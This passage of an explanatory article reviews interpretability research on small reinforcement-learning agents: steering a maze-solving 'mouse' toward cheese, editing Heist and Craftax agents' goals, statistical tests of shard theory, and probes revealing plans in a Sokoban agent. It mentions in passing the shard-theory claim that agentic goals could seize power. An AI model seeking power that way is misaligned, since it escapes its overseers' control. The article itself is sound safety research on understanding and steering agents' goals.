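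The first layer has some channels specific to one object, including five that detect blue keys with over 90% accuracy. Later layers mostly reuse the same channels for all four objects. When the agent walked the same route with a different object at the end each time, the activations in these shared channels rose and fell in much the same way each time, with correlations above 0.9, but their overall level depended on the object.

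This suggested an even simpler edit than the ones in the maze. In a cross-shaped level without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of the four objects, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the student added 4.8 to *every* activation in one of the later layers, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of trials. Steering vectors like those from the maze project were far less effective. But it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

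The student's explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects each object, the activations around that object rise toward zero. Adding a constant to the whole layer therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the agent would normally be looking for a later key. When the student set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went to the remaining arm.

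So negative activations carry the main signal in Heist, though they seemed to be mostly noise in channel 55. The number of objects may not be the only reason for the difference, because the Heist network also has only a third as many convolutional layers. Most of the results come from a single snapshot of one network, and the offsets push its activations outside their normal range.

Other agents may have no comparable signal to edit. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a project from a later round of the MATS program, trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The project then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observation,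 so there was no sign that the agent represented a goal beyond what was obvious from its situation. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, while penalizing large changes to the weights. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights back into the original agent made it perform as well as the retrained copies. The researcher could usually combine the weights for two different rewards, and the agent then pursued both.

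The researcher interprets these sets of weights as "goal-conditioned reflexes" and found no evidence of long-term planning that could be redirected to a new goal. Each reflex was tied to something the agent had already learned to do, such as fighting or gathering. The maze edits are more flexible in one respect, because the same channel can send the mouse to many squares without retraining. But the mouse still treats each square as a place where there might be cheese.

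## What predicts the agent's choice, and what that says about shard theory

The edits show that the network can send the mouse to many squares, but they don't show why the unedited mouse heads for the cheese in some mazes and away from it in others. Turner's team expected shard theory to help explain this. They ran the mouse in thousands of mazes and looked for features that predict whether it gets the cheese.

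### Shard theory and the forecasts

Turner and Quintin Pope first proposed shard theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward center, and the brain reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

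The theory also includes much broader claims. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses that the forum user LawrenceC found in it, including some that maze experiments couldn't test, such as the claim that agentic shards will seize power. One reader of the March post couldn't see what the project had to do with shard theory apart from the team's name. Turner replied that several of the theory's claims are relevant. According to the theory, agents have multiple goals, each active in certain contexts, and an agent's history of reward helps predict which goals a new situation will activate. The theory also claims that each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards," that researchers can influence separately.

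In training, the mouse earned its reward by moving toward cheese. The cheese was always near the top-right corner and usually near the mouse by the time the paths split. If shard theory is right, cheese in a new maze should attract the mouse more strongly when the situation resembles training.

Before publishing any results, the team invited readers to make forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). Among other things, the team asked how likely it was that the network had a single objective it planned around, several goals that depended on context, or something weirder. Four readers gave numbers. One put 80% on the single objective, while another put 0.5% on it and 99% on "something weirder." Only one of the four thought several context-dependent goals were most likely, at 60%.

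Turner promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, but the series ended after four posts without one. The March post does say that the team used shard theory to predict one of its main findings, that the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks close even when the path to it is long. Without the retrospective, readers can't check how confident the team was.

Some readers made similar predictions without using shard theory. One predicted that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter instead of distance through the maze, and thought a convolutional network would most easily learn to go to any nearby cheese. This reader had already discussed the results with the team and warned that this might have influenced the answers. Another gave a 70% chance that straight-line distance would matter after controlling for other factors. The finding would therefore be only modest evidence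 for shard theory in particular.

### Three distances

Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the paths to the cheese and the corner. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

They measured 11 features of each maze. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, either in a straight line or in steps along the path. The last was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game grid. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Their final model has three features:

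log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405·C − 0.577·S − 0.516·E

C is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, S is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and E is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The coefficients must apply to rescaled distances, because with raw distances the mouse would almost never get cheese more than a few squares from the corner. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as any of these distances increases. The model predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes.

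| Feature | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy of the model without it | Other maze networks where its coefficient is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% | 12 of 12 |
| S: decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | 81.9% | 12 of 12 |
| E: decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% | 8 of 12 |

C is the strongest predictor, and behavior in individual mazes supports this. In one maze from the March post, the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't take even a two-square detour. One reader found this surprising because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in the image. Turner replied that, by the same reasoning, it should be surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right at all.

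The evidence for S includes an experiment in which the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Because the mouse samples its actions, a longer path also gives it more chances to go astray after it initially heads for the cheese, but that cannot explain the change in its first move.

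### Why straight-line distance matters

Suppose that the mouse has two fixed goals, cheese worth V_cheese and the corner worth V_corner, and discounts each by a factor γ for every step it has to walk. It should choose the cheese when

γ^S · V_cheese > γ^K · V_corner

where K is the number of steps from the decision square to the corner. Straight-line distances don't appear anywhere. If two mazes have the same S and K, this agent makes the same choice in both, even if the cheese is just behind a wall in one and on the far side of the picture in the other. An effect of E that remains after accounting for S would therefore count against this simple model. Mini and colleagues claim in the paper that there is such an effect, and conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it.

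But S and E are hard to separate because they are strongly correlated (0.886). Dan Braun, a reader of the March post, warned that with correlation this strong, even the signs of the coefficients can be misleading. Grietzer and Turner calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how much correlation between features increases the uncertainty of each coefficient. The factor was about 4.65 for both S and E, above the usual warning level of 4, and only 1.05 for C.

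On a statistician's advice, Grietzer and Turner looked for features that predicted the outcome on their own and kept the same sign when other features were added or removed. They repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and C, S and E passed. They also tried 200 random subsets of the features, and S and E never changed sign. C did a few times, although the paper reports no sign changes for any of the three. Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that the procedure isn't fully rigorous. Repeated splits of the same data also can't show whether a pattern would appear in new mazes.

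Other results cast more doubt on E:

- Removing it from the model lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. Removing S costs even less, 0.5 points, as one would expect if each can largely stand in for the other. S has the maze edits to support it, whereas similar edits for E were harder to make and gave mixed results.
- In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing E didn't lower accuracy at all.
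- The team fitted the same model to 12 other networks in the series, using about 550 mazes for each. E's coefficient was exactly zero in three of them and positive in one.

The paper also gives E a coefficient of +0.523 in a regression on six features, which would mean the mouse prefers cheese that looks farther away. The plus sign is probably a typo, since the April post gives −0.523 for the same regression.

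Grietzer and Turner express low confidence in E in the April post, and Turner regretted making it a headline result in March. The paper, published six months later, is cautious about E in its appendix, but its main text presents the effect as established. C is a better basis for the argument. Like E, it is a straight-line distance that the simple discounting model leaves out, and removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points.

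The regressions also contain some evidence for discounting. In March the team found that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top-right region. They had expected the opposite, because such a situation is less like training, and they later called the result a statistical artifact. A commenter argued that if a longer walk makes the cheese less attractive, it should make the corner less attractive too, which would explain the result.

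A second result points the same way. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner raises the model's accuracy to 84.1%, with a positive coefficient. Grietzer and Turner declined to interpret the positive sign because it is negative when they use the feature alone, and they saw no intuitive mechanism for it. But the mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, and its length is S + K. With S fixed, a longer path means a larger K. The positive coefficient therefore means that the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese when the corner is more steps away, as a discounting agent would be.

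### From predictable choices to several goals

Mini and colleagues argue that if features of the maze predict which goal the network pursues, its choice depends on context and isn't random. They conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals. The regression is good evidence that the choice depends on context, but weaker evidence that the network has several goals, because a network with one complicated goal could be just as predictable.

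The team also had to correct its idea of the agent's goals. It had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and had dismissed mazes like seed 0, where the mouse stops well short of the corner, as exceptions. In the March post, Mini and colleagues call this a mistake and say that the agent's goals are richer than these two, though they still believe it has some kind of top-right goal. The regression can't help identify any others. It only records whether the mouse got the cheese, so it treats a mouse that walked to the corner the same as one that settled halfway up the right-hand side.

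### Belief or motivation?

The March post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation." A commenter asked why the channel wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, the agent has to update its picture of the maze but not its desires.

Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's position, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner argued that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that don't look like motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese if there is any. On this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese also changes the motivation.

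The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it's hard to know which false belief would make it pet all the cats in its environment, for example. Editing its values might work better. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in understanding how training forms motivations than in controlling agents this way.

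Turner's definition makes the dispute partly about words, but part of it can still be tested. An edit that changes only motivation should make the mouse walk to cheese it currently detects but ignores, without moving or strengthening the evidence of cheese. The team's edits don't clearly do this. Retargeting changes the apparent position of the cheese, and subtracting the cheese vector often acts like hiding it. Both results fit the belief interpretation at least as well as the motivation interpretation.

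### A cleverer utility function

Grietzer and Turner suggest a single utility function that might explain their two strongest effects, C and S. The agent gets some value on every turn, and gets more when it is closer to the top-right corner. Being on the cheese adds a constant amount. The agent discounts future value and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. In symbols, it maximizes

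Σₜ γᵗ · [1/d(xₜ) + c · 1(xₜ = x_cheese)]

where xₜ is its position at step t, d is the distance to the corner, and the second term adds c whenever the agent is on the cheese. (The formula would need a cap at the corner itself, where d is zero.) To this agent, cheese near the corner is an excellent place to stop, because it can collect both kinds of value there. Cheese that takes many steps to reach is worth less because of the discounting.

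This function does not include E, so a clear effect of E would be evidence against it. The weakness of E is therefore a bigger problem here than for the argument against simple discounting. Grietzer and Turner doubted that such a function would predict the mouse's behavior well in detail, but they thought the idea deserved "a fair shot." They did not fit it to the data.

Their other reason for preferring shards is a weak suspicion that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be inconsistent with maximizing any fixed utility function. Data from decision squares alone can't show this, but Grietzer and Turner point out that vector fields could, since they cover every square. Even if the mouse is consistent, they think a description in terms of shards might be simpler than a utility function containing a strange mixture of distances.

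### Is the network too simple?

A commenter on the April post argued that the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. The commenter suggested that a stronger network might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, get the cheese more often, and look more like an agent pursuing a single goal. Turner thought learning such an algorithm was "basically ruled out" without large changes to the architecture, because search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. He also thought the network was easily strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer.

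The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. They offered to bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained on the same mazes would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%, but gave no odds. The discussion ended without a bet, and nobody in it reported running the experiment.

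The commenter also suspected that the training mazes mattered more than the algorithm. They expected that an agent trained with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right corners would go to cheese almost anywhere. Turner expected the behavior to survive many small changes to the training, since even the network trained with cheese in the top-right 15 by 15 squares sometimes ignores it. But he agreed that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares across the maze might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. Such a result would be compatible with shard theory, in which goals depend on what earned reward. The mouse's divided behavior may therefore reflect unusually narrow training more than it reflects how trained agents behave in general.

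### Did training select for reward?

In a later comment on the March post, Turner concluded more broadly that the result refutes "extremely confident versions" of the view that training selects for goals that maximize reward. He wrote that people often describe training as selecting policies that maximize reward, with the network's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others) only breaking ties. Going to the top-right region doesn't maximize reward when the cheese could be on any of 25 squares there. If reward took priority over everything else, he argued, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.

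Another commenter asked whether anyone held this view, arguing that inductive biases clearly do more than break ties. If reward always came first, training would almost always produce networks that memorized the data, and the commenter had never really seen anyone predict that.

Turner's argument also has a gap, because many policies could do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Going to the top-right region and then to the cheese works in training, and one reader forecast almost exactly this policy for large mazes. The network as a whole got nearly all the available reward, so even the tie-breaker view is compatible with the mouse's behavior. The result counts against a narrower claim, that each goal inside a trained network must maximize reward by itself.

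### A network that learned to plan

Research on another game has since shown that this kind of training can produce planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how its moves change the level.

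They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict which way it would push a box from each square. The probes predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations to change a predicted push changed the actual push about 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any one, because the agent tended not to make pushes that would get a box stuck. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), whose probe design the study partly adapted, concurrently found a similar plan representation and tested it on 200 handmade levels.

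The agent's plans also improve with more computation. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in circles even though each step reduces its reward, and its plan improves faster while it circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six extra steps to process the level before moving, about 75% of the early circling disappeared.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some channels each represent a direction, and a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box that way from there. The filters between these channels extend the plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative activations mark obstacles. Nobody has traced the maze network's route-finding in as much detail.

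The Sokoban network is recurrent. It runs its three main layers three times before each move and carries their activations over to the next move, so it can keep improving a plan. The maze network processes each picture once and carries nothing over to the next move. These results are therefore compatible with Turner's view that search would need a very different architecture, especially as the 2024 study found little evidence that the Sokoban agent searches in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. But the same study also found a plan representation that affects behavior in a network without recurrence, so recurrence isn't necessary for representing a plan.

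Turner told the commenter who proposed the DreamerV3 test that an agent made of shards can also plan, choosing actions by predicting their consequences. He rejects the idea that such an agent must be searching for the best way to achieve one objective that stays the same in every situation.
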